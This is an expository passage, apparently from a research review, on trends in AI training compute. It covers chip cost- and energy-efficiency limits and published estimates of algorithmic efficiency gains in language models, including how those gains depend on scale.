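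Epoch AI's measure also leaves out the gain from using numbers with fewer bits. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers with half as many bits gets the same score. By this measure, the GB300 scores 2.3 times as high per dollar as the H100 did in 2025. A developer who also moves from 8-bit to 4-bit training when switching from the H100 to the GB300 gets 4.7 times as many operations per dollar.

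These prices are for buying a chip, but many developers rent. Observer reports that those who renewed leases on H100-generation chips in 2026 agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. When chips are scarce, a dollar can buy less computing even as chips improve.

### The energy limit

Ho and colleagues estimated how many operations per joule CMOS chips could ever reach. They added up two costs:

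energy per operation = (transistors switched × energy per switch) + (wires charged × capacitance per metre × length of each wire × voltage²)

Switching a transistor takes a minimum amount of energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Switching reliably takes more, and Ho and colleagues allowed for 10 to 300 times this minimum. They assumed that an operation on 4-bit numbers switches 30 to 3,000 transistors and charges the same number of wires, at 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

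They then drew values at random from these ranges. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five either way. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so to compare it with this estimate they assumed that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that assumption, the central estimate implies that chips could become 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100.

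Rubin hasn't come much closer to the limit. Its 4-bit speed and power give 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about 240 to 310 times below the limit. In 16-bit arithmetic, it is 130 to 170 times below. The gap is wider in 4-bit arithmetic because Rubin does only about nine times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones, while theory would allow sixteen times as many.

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has grown about 40% a year (Rahman, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). At that rate, a 207-fold gain from the H100 would take 16 years, until about 2038. A standard deviation either way moves the date to 2033 or 2043. Physics therefore probably won't stop chips from improving this decade, though engineering or cost could stop them sooner. The limit applies only to chips that turn the energy of each switch into heat. It doesn't cover reversible circuits,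 which recover some of that energy, or computing with light, but neither is close to replacing current chips.

Energy also limits how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If electricity prices stayed flat, computing even on free chips at the energy limit would be only about 2,300 times cheaper than on an H100.

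### A halt in chips and a halt in spending

By Epoch AI's estimates, training compute grows fivefold a year and spending on it grows 3.5-fold, which implies that the FLOP each dollar buys grows 1.43-fold. On a logarithmic scale, FLOP per dollar accounts for 22% of the growth in compute (log 1.43 / log 5) and spending for 78%. Compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year if FLOP per dollar stopped improving and spending kept its pace, but only 1.43-fold if spending stopped growing instead.

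| What stops | Growth of training compute per year | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5× | 1.4 years | 3,125× |
| Chip improvement | 3.5× | 1.8 years | 525× |
| Growth in spending | 1.43× | 6.5 years | 6× |

If chips stopped improving, a tenfold larger training run would be delayed by about five months, compared with five years if spending stopped growing.

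These figures are rough because the two growth rates come from different samples and periods. The compute trend covers frontier language models since 2020, and many models have no cost estimate. If compute grew fourfold a year, FLOP per dollar would supply only 10% of the growth, and at sixfold, 30%. The cost figure matters even more. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI previously estimated, FLOP per dollar would grow 2.1-fold and supply 46%, making the two halts almost equally bad.

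But a 2.1-fold gain is well above the 1.49-fold that Epoch AI measures directly from chip sales. Shorter number formats could explain part of the difference, since one doubling of speed, spread over five years, adds about 15% a year. The newer cost estimate fits the sales data better. Genewein and colleagues' figures for the past decade, 2.5-fold growth in investment and 1.5-fold in hardware, put hardware's share at 31%. Spending has the larger share in all of these estimates, though only by a small margin with the older cost figure.

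The calculation also assumes that neither rate affects the other, which is unlikely. Investors might spend less if new chips were no better than the old ones. But chips would stay useful for longer, because nothing better would replace them.

Prices could also keep falling for a while after chips stopped improving. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it sells its products for roughly four times what they cost to make. If competition drove prices down to that cost, a dollar would buy four times as much computing from the same chips, equal to about three and a half years of progress at 49% a year. Nvidia would never willingly cut prices that far, since the margin also pays for designing the next chip. But if spending stopped growing, buyers would have more bargaining power, and compute could for a time grow faster than 1.43-fold a year.

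## How algorithmic efficiency is measured, and how fast it improves

Developers can also get more out of the chips they already have by training models in better ways. This gain is harder to measure than a hardware gain, which can be read off a specification sheet. Researchers have to infer it from each model's training compute, capability and release date. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts published estimates at between threefold and 60-fold a year. Some of that spread is statistical noise, but some arises because the estimates measure different things.

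### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed level

The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and see how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, picked the level of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained newer designs until they matched that accuracy, and counted the compute:

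training compute = FLOP per image × images per pass through the data × number of passes

By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. The total compute depends on the number of passes and the compute each pass takes. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as much compute, for a net gain of 4.3-fold. EfficientNet (2019) reduced both, with 22 times fewer passes at half the compute each, which gives the 44-fold gain.

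The result is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the size of the training adjustments shrinks during a run. This hardly affected the newer models' final accuracy but often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold, because they reached AlexNet's accuracy sooner. The rate also varies by task. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years.

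This method can't count progress made before a model first reaches the chosen level. Matching AlexNet with earlier methods would have taken far more compute, but nobody trained a system that way. Hernandez and Brown suspect that these uncounted gains are larger than the ones they measured. They suggest, for example, that scaling up an early game-playing program to AlphaGo's strength at Go could have taken over 1,000 times as much compute.

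### Adding time to a scaling law

The other method uses models of every level at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They took the Chinchilla formula and let its two penalties, for finite model size and finite data, shrink over time:

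L = (A/N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−qt)

The new variable t is the publication date, in years from a reference year, and p and q are the rates at which the penalties shrink when N and D stay the same. The formula omits E, the lowest possible loss, because it could not be estimated precisely from the data and including it made little difference to the result.

Shrinking the size penalty by e^(−pt) has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by e^((p/α)t). Better methods therefore make a model perform as if its size were growing at the rate p/α and its data at the rate q/β. Since compute is 6ND, the two rates add up:

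growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = p/α + q/β

time for the required compute to halve = ln 2 / (p/α + q/β)

Ho and colleagues found that the required compute halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), a 2.7-fold gain a year (1.8 to 6.4). They also tried around 90 versions of the formula. Pooling the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a halving time of 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, equivalent to a gain of between 1.6-fold and 256-fold a year.

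The time terms depend on comparing models of similar size and data from different years. If the later ones have lower loss, the fit attributes the difference to better methods. Comparing models of different sizes from the same year shows how much size matters, which determines α. But models grew larger as methods improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate. If every model in a given year had been the same size, and every model the next year four times as large, separating them would be impossible. Size and year are less closely correlated in the real data, but the correlation is one reason for the wide intervals.

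The estimate also covers only pretraining, and it measures loss rather than capability. It can't separate better data from better use of the same data. When Ho and colleagues extended their estimates from 2014 to 2023, they got a gain of about 22,000-fold, but their data doesn't directly show even a 10,000-fold gain. The benefit of some innovations depends on scale, so a rate fitted across all sizes may not hold at any particular size.

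### When laboratories differ

The formula assumes that everyone's methods are equally good at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that differences between laboratories could make the true rate much faster or slower than the estimate, perhaps nine times slower. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 paper, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 review of the evidence for Epoch AI. If the halving time were nine times as long, it would be 6.3 years, and efficiency would improve by only 12% a year.

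The direction of the error depends on whether the laboratories with the most compute have better or worse methods than the others. If their methods are better, their large models do well partly because of those methods, but the fit attributes all of the advantage to size. That makes α too high, and since the rate is p/α + q/β, the estimated rate is too low. If laboratories with weaker methods compensate with more compute, large models perform poorly for their size. The fit then underestimates the effect of compute and counts gains from growing compute as better methods, so the estimated rate is too high.

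Both patterns are plausible. Well-funded laboratories can hire more researchers and run more experiments, but some very large models appear to have relied on compute to make up for inefficient training. Nobody can correct the estimate without knowing which pattern dominates in the 231 models, so its published interval understates the uncertainty.

### Comparing models within a family

One way to reduce this problem is to measure the value of compute only among models that the same developer trained with the same methods and data. Ho and colleagues did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (before rescaling). They modelled capability as

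C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k within model families, then used it to work out b for every model. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much. Algorithmic efficiency therefore improved about sixfold a year.

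Only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. They give very different answers.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7 to 50 |

A lower k means that a given increase in compute adds less capability, so better methods must account for more of the progress. The range of estimates, from no improvement to 50-fold a year, therefore depends largely on how the scores of 12 models rise with size. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

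Estimating k from every model with known compute gives a higher value, 0.22, and a gain of only 2.7-fold a year (95% interval 1.1 to 6.5). This estimate uses more data, but newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit again attributes some of the gain from better methods to compute. The 2.7-fold figure is therefore probably too low.

### How fast others catch up

Hernandez and Brown's approach gives much higher rates when applied to recent language models. Aaron Scher made one such estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and took compute figures from Epoch AI. For each of several scores on the index, he found the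 first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He then fitted a line to the decline in compute over time.

The median rate across these scores was 16-fold a year. The geometric mean, weighted by how much Scher trusted each line, was 57-fold. The individual rates ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold.

The 30,000-fold rate shows how the method can go wrong. The first model on that line was xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute or less. The gap reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies, not a week of progress, so differences between laboratories distort this method too. Comparing OpenAI's GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4 gives an even higher rate, 244-million-fold a year, because GPT-5 performed about equally well with about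 a fifth of the compute and came out only a month later.

When Scher removed two outliers, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that such scattered results make the method unreliable, but agreed that threefold is too low for catching up. Scher's best guess, which also draws on other evidence, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

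### Why catching up is cheaper

The first developer to reach a capability has to work out how to do it, with no better model to learn from. Later developers know that it is possible and can often find out which methods worked. They can also train their own models on the first model's outputs.

Training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT while using 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. This is a gain of more than thirtyfold only if the count leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not exist. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it may do little for a developer trying to go beyond the best model available.

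Developers often don't disclose distillation, so it is hard to say how much it contributes. The main Rosetta Stone estimate excluded models known to be distilled. Including them lowered it only from sixfold to fivefold a year, but some of the models it kept may also have learned from stronger ones.

Later developers can also train specifically for a benchmark that may not have existed when the first developers trained their models. Scher's index includes tasks in which models use software tools, which almost nobody trained for two years earlier. Older models therefore score poorly on it relative to their compute, and the gain looks larger than it would on a test equally new to both generations. Ho's review makes only a small reduction for this, since models trained on such tasks also improve at others.

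Missing compute figures also make efficiency growth look faster than it is. Scher's data mostly count only pretraining, because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for post-training. He thinks post-training adds less than 10% for most of the models he used. If it had instead grown over two years from almost nothing to as much as pretraining, the newer models' real training compute would be twice the recorded amount. The data would then overstate efficiency growth by a factor of 1.4 a year, and correcting for this would lower the estimate from 16-fold a year to about 11-fold.

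Reasoning models can also need less training compute because they use more compute when they answer. Scher compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with its Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later. The newer model did better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a gain of around 40-fold a year in training efficiency. But it costs about as much per token and writes many more tokens, so it is more expensive to run, and some of the measured saving in training comes from shifting compute to inference.

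The relevant rate depends on the question. A government that limits training compute to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach needs the catch-up rate, because it has to lower the limit as reaching those capabilities takes less compute. Barnett lists continued algorithmic progress among the developments that could make such limits unworkable. Forecasting the best future models requires the rate at the frontier, where developers have no stronger model to use as a teacher.

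### Two comparisons across the years

Comparing individual models gives a rough check on these figures. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. It scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and training compute can't explain the difference.

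To convert the difference in scores into a difference in compute, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with pretraining compute among OpenAI's earlier GPT models, which did not reason before answering. It estimated how much compute it would take to reach gpt-oss-20b's score on that trend, then divided that by GPT-3's compute to get the efficiency gain. The gain was two- to fivefold a year, which compounds to about 40- to 4,000-fold over the slightly more than five years between the two models. Matching gpt-oss-20b with the older methods would therefore have taken roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

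This calculation has errors in both directions. The earlier GPT models also improved through better methods, so the curve overstates how much compute helped, which lowers the estimate. But gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers and may have learned from a stronger model, and developers have targeted MMLU for years, all of which would raise the estimate.

The other comparison starts from OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, the open-source project nanochat matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, attributes about sixfold of this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold works out to 1.9-fold a year. The essay attributes more of that to better data than to better learning algorithms, though this split is a guess.

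Both comparisons give slower rates than Scher's. They cover longer periods, and the nanochat comparison uses a level of performance that takes very little compute to reach. Methods that help at large scale have little effect with so little compute.

### Putting the estimates together

The table converts the main estimates to yearly gains.

| Estimate | Models | What stays fixed | Gain per year | Interval |
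|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 | Loss on text | 2.7× | 1.8 to 6.4 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier language models | Capability score | 6× | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| MIRI, median | Language models, 2023 to 2025 | Score on an index of benchmarks | 16× | Scher's guess of 20×: 2 to 200 (80%) |

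Ho's best guess in the 2026 review is that algorithmic efficiency, including gains from post-training, improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He stresses that this is a judgement and could change from day to day. An estimate derived from METR's time horizons is threefold a year, also with a wide interval.

The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use overlapping data and nearly all rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Still, the problems above don't all bias the estimates in the same direction, and the within-family comparison and the gpt-oss-20b example, which use quite different methods, both suggest that efficiency improves severalfold each year. That rate seems likely for recent models, but the evidence here doesn't support a more precise figure.

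A tenfold yearly gain is also hard to believe over long periods. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its training would be about a million times as efficient, even though the two models' designs have a lot in common. Ho suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better data and a few methods whose benefit depends on scale. Progress may also have sped up recently. In either case, today's rate would be a poor guide to what happens if compute stops growing.

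The uncertainty also affects other calculations. The formula for the best length of a training run gives 8.6 months if efficiency triples every year, and 4.6 months if it grows tenfold every year.

### Efficiency when models answer

All of these estimates concern the compute needed to train a model. The compute it uses to answer questions can fall at a different rate. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied how much it costs to run models on benchmarks of science, mathematics and software engineering. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token at the time, and fitted this equation to prices from April 2024 to November 2025:

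log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × t

The coefficient β₂ measures how the price changes over time at a fixed score. For models that offered the best value at release, the price fell five- to tenfold a year.

Prices also fall when competition cuts profit margins or chips get cheaper. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at openly released models, whose prices should be close to cost because any company can run them. They then divided out the improvement in hardware, about 1.3-fold a year, which left an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year. For the science benchmark, the gain is 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

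This is close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining, but it measures something else. The compute needed to generate each token depends on the model's size but not on how much text it trained on. A developer can therefore reduce it by training a smaller model on more text, even if training then takes more compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with half of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters would reach the same loss if it trained on 2.6 times as much text. Each token would then take half as much compute to generate, which doubles inference efficiency without any new method, but training would take 30% more compute.

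Distillation also affects the two differently. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the gain at inference, because small models improve whenever developers train better large models to distill from. If so, the threefold gain depends partly on continued investment in large training runs, and might slow if those runs stopped growing.

The inference rate also varies with the level of performance. Among all the models that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the price of reaching the highest range of scores on the science benchmark fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. But the price of running the best available models rose three- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning.

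## Which innovations made training more efficient, and why the gains depend on scale

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that a language model in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute than one in 2012 to reach the same loss. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions by rebuilding older methods and training small models with them. Moving from a pre-2017 network to a current one, with every change they tested, cut the required compute only 7.9-fold. Published estimates attribute a further gain of about twofold to mixture-of-experts designs, threefold to better datasets and 1.6-fold to better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. These gains multiply to about 76-fold, which is short of 22,000 by a factor of 290.

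Their explanation is that the biggest gains grow with compute, so small experiments can't show them. They therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function rather than a single number:

f(C) = compute the older method needs to match the newer one / C

where C is the compute used with the newer method. For a scale-independent innovation, f(C) is the same at every scale. For a scale-dependent one, it changes with C.

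### Changing one component at a time

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design from 2017 in which each token can draw directly on any earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped its components for alternatives one at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

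| Component | Purpose | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Before each block's computation instead of after | 1.87× |
| Optimizer | Turns errors into parameter adjustments | AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Position encoding | Marks where each token stands in the text | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
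| Activation function | Makes the network's computation non-linear | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the adjustments as training goes on | Comparison of three common schedules | under 1.05× |

These gains don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro Transformer" with older versions of the normalization, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate results predicts that the current version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. For all the changes since the pre-2017 network, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain instead of 7.9-fold. They suggest that an old part may work worse among new parts than it did among the old ones.

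The size of this effect is uncertain, because the measured figures come from curves fitted across many model sizes. In individual training runs, the gain was 2.7-fold over the Retro Transformer, much closer to the prediction, and 5.9-fold over the pre-2017 network. By either measure, the gains at this scale are small.

### LSTMs and Transformers

The pre-2017 network was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. To see how its disadvantage changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, then fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute:

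loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the lowest loss possible on this text.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Current Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

On logarithmic axes, each formula is a straight line with slope −α. The two Transformers have nearly the same slope, so the newer components give roughly the same gain at every scale. Changing the optimizer hardly changed the slope either. The LSTM's line is clearly shallower, meaning extra compute helps it less.

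To find the gain, set the LSTM's loss equal to the current Transformer's and solve for the LSTM's compute:

39.7 × (LSTM compute)^(−0.067) = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

f(C) = (LSTM compute) / C ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.388

The exponent 0.388 is the ratio of the two slopes minus one (0.093/0.067 − 1), so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.4. If the slopes were equal, the exponent would be zero and the gain would be the same at every level of compute.

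| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.70 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15× |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.73 | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ | 91× |
| 10²⁰ | 3.09 | 5.4 × 10²² | 540× |
| 10²² | 2.68 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,200× |

Only the first row is close to the range of the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels. They cite a 60-fold gain from Ho and colleagues for the same transition, but the March 2024 text of that study gives a median of 7.2-fold (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), from a comparison of 103 Transformers with 127 other models.

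When a gain depends on scale, its size also depends on which method's compute is held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues formally define C as the older method's compute, but their constants reproduce their headline results only if C is the Transformer's compute. An LSTM would need about 3,600 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. But a Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP using about 1/360 as much compute.

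### The move from Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's

The other scale-dependent gain came from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' split of compute between parameters and data with the one Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. This change required no new design. Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' error to their use of small models, a parameter count that excluded the parameters that store the vocabulary, and a warm-up period of the same length for every run.

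Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the error would cost. They wrote Kaplan's advice as

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

and put these values into the original Chinchilla formula. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a developer following Kaplan would train a model with 50 billion parameters on just 43 billion tokens. The best allocation reaches the same loss with 3.7 times less compute. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two recipes are about equally good, whereas at 10²⁴ the formula gives an 18-fold gain. The gap widens because the data grows so slowly under Kaplan's rule that the loss from limited data soon dominates.

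This may also explain why the correction took until 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, the 3.7-fold gain shrinks to 2.4-fold. It is also unclear how closely developers followed Kaplan's advice. For Gopher's budget of about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives roughly 720 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, but Gopher was less than half that size and was trained on more than twice as much text.

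### Adding up the gains

With these results, Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the total gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's allocation | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and newer components | 2.6× | 12% |
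| All changes | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. Using the corrected Chinchilla constants would hardly change this share. The 352-fold figure is the Transformer's fitted advantage divided by the Chinchilla gain, so a smaller Chinchilla gain would make the Transformer gain larger and leave their product the same.

A total of 3,360-fold equals 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data, better tokenizers and many small untested innovations could account for the difference, or the extrapolation could be wrong. Ho and colleagues' estimate is itself very uncertain, so even a close match would be weak evidence for the reconstruction.

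The total also depends heavily on the chosen endpoint. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to the larger compute budgets of 2025 and estimated a 21,400-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses that figure.

### Progress measured against a chosen baseline

If gains depend on scale, an old innovation can look like continuing progress. Suppose developers adopt the Transformer and change nothing else, but use more compute every year. Their models would pull further ahead of LSTMs trained with the same compute. A researcher who measures efficiency against LSTMs would record an improvement each year, although nobody had found a better method since the Transformer.

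Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, or experts. Dense Transformers use all their parameters on every token. In the example, training compute grows 4.1-fold a year while the method stays the same. Efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant relative to dense Transformers, because the assumed advantage over dense Transformers is always twofold.

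Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% measures how quickly the benefit of having switched from LSTMs to Transformers grows, not how quickly researchers are finding methods better than today's. An estimate of algorithmic progress over a period that includes the switch combines the two, so it can be extrapolated only if compute keeps growing and the advantage keeps widening.

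### How far the extrapolation holds

The reconstruction extrapolates from very small models. The largest runs used roughly 1 to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the 6ND rule, but the conclusions are about models trained with nearly 100,000 times as much. The extrapolation is even longer for LSTMs, because an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match the 2023 Transformer, over 100 million times what the largest LSTM in the experiments used. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, finds the result plausible but is wary of relying on one paper. He notes that scale dependence could itself change with scale, so a gap that widens among small models might stop widening among large ones.

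Small errors in the slopes also have a large effect on the estimated total gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's slope and the Transformer's by 25% either way, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

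Transformers have also shown different slopes in different studies, which is another reason for caution. The small models in this study gave 0.093, and other researchers using the same tokenizer got 0.092 to 0.106, but the Chinchilla experiments gave 0.154. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to a different tokenizer and different data. If the slope also steepens in larger models, extending a straight line from small ones will give the wrong answer.

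The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Larger Transformers had more layers, up to 16, while the LSTM had one layer at every size. Of the 20.5 million parameters in the largest LSTM, about 19.3 million store the vocabulary, leaving about 1.2 million to process the text. During training, corrections reached back only 32 tokens in the LSTM, compared with 128 in the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues followed the best published recipe for LSTMs and found that a two-layer version did worse, but they acknowledge that researchers have spent years tuning Transformers at scale and very little time on LSTMs.

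A modernised LSTM does much better. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP for a single run. xLSTM reached a lower loss than a dense Transformer at every level of compute they compared. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. xLSTM needs less compute to combine tokens, which leaves more for the rest of the model, and they trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, a length at which the Transformer's attention to all earlier tokens takes a lot of compute. The result is consistent with the historical account, since nobody had xLSTM in 2017, but it suggests that much of the measured gap comes from the old LSTM recipe rather than from reading text one token at a time.

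Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data quality and left out post-training. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain that improvement, because their gains grow only when compute does. Better data is a more natural explanation.

### Mixture of experts and newer designs

The reconstruction stops in 2023 and assumes that mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain. But Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* that the advantage over dense models widens as models and training budgets grow. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at Ant Group for *Towards Greater Leverage* and found the same. Their fitted formula predicts a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP.

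They tested this prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. One was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The other had 17.5 billion parameters but used only 0.85 billion of them for each token, so its training took about a seventh as much compute. The second model reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks.

Replacing the twofold gain with a sevenfold one would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360-fold to about 12,000-fold, and the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 97%. However, the sevenfold gain comes from a 2025 design with many small experts, so it should not be credited to 2023 models. The theory is also less settled than the experiments. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law without changing the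 exponents.

Researchers disagree about whether changes within the Transformer family can alter the exponents. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that features shared by all current language models determine these exponents. One such feature is softmax, the function that turns a network's output into probabilities. They expect the loss above the floor to fall as C^(−1/6), with new architectures or data changing only the coefficient in front. Gundlach and colleagues' two Transformers fit this view in having nearly identical slopes, but their slope of 0.093 does not match one sixth, although Liu and Gore's formula applies only to large, well-trained models. Liu and Gore present their view as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

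Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They start training a shallow network and add layers partway through, reasoning that networks learn simple patterns early and need depth mainly for the complicated patterns they learn later. Compared with a standard Transformer, this cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The second figure comes from a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight times the largest compute budget used to fit the scaling curve, and the model's loss matched the curve's prediction.

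That is better evidence at scale than the LSTM comparison, but the effect is much smaller. Chen and colleagues project a gain of 2.7-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP, which means the gain rises by about 12% with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 140% for the move from LSTMs to Transformers. Researchers evidently still find scale-dependent innovations, but none of these newer ones has an effect close to the Transformer's.

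### Small developers and fixed compute

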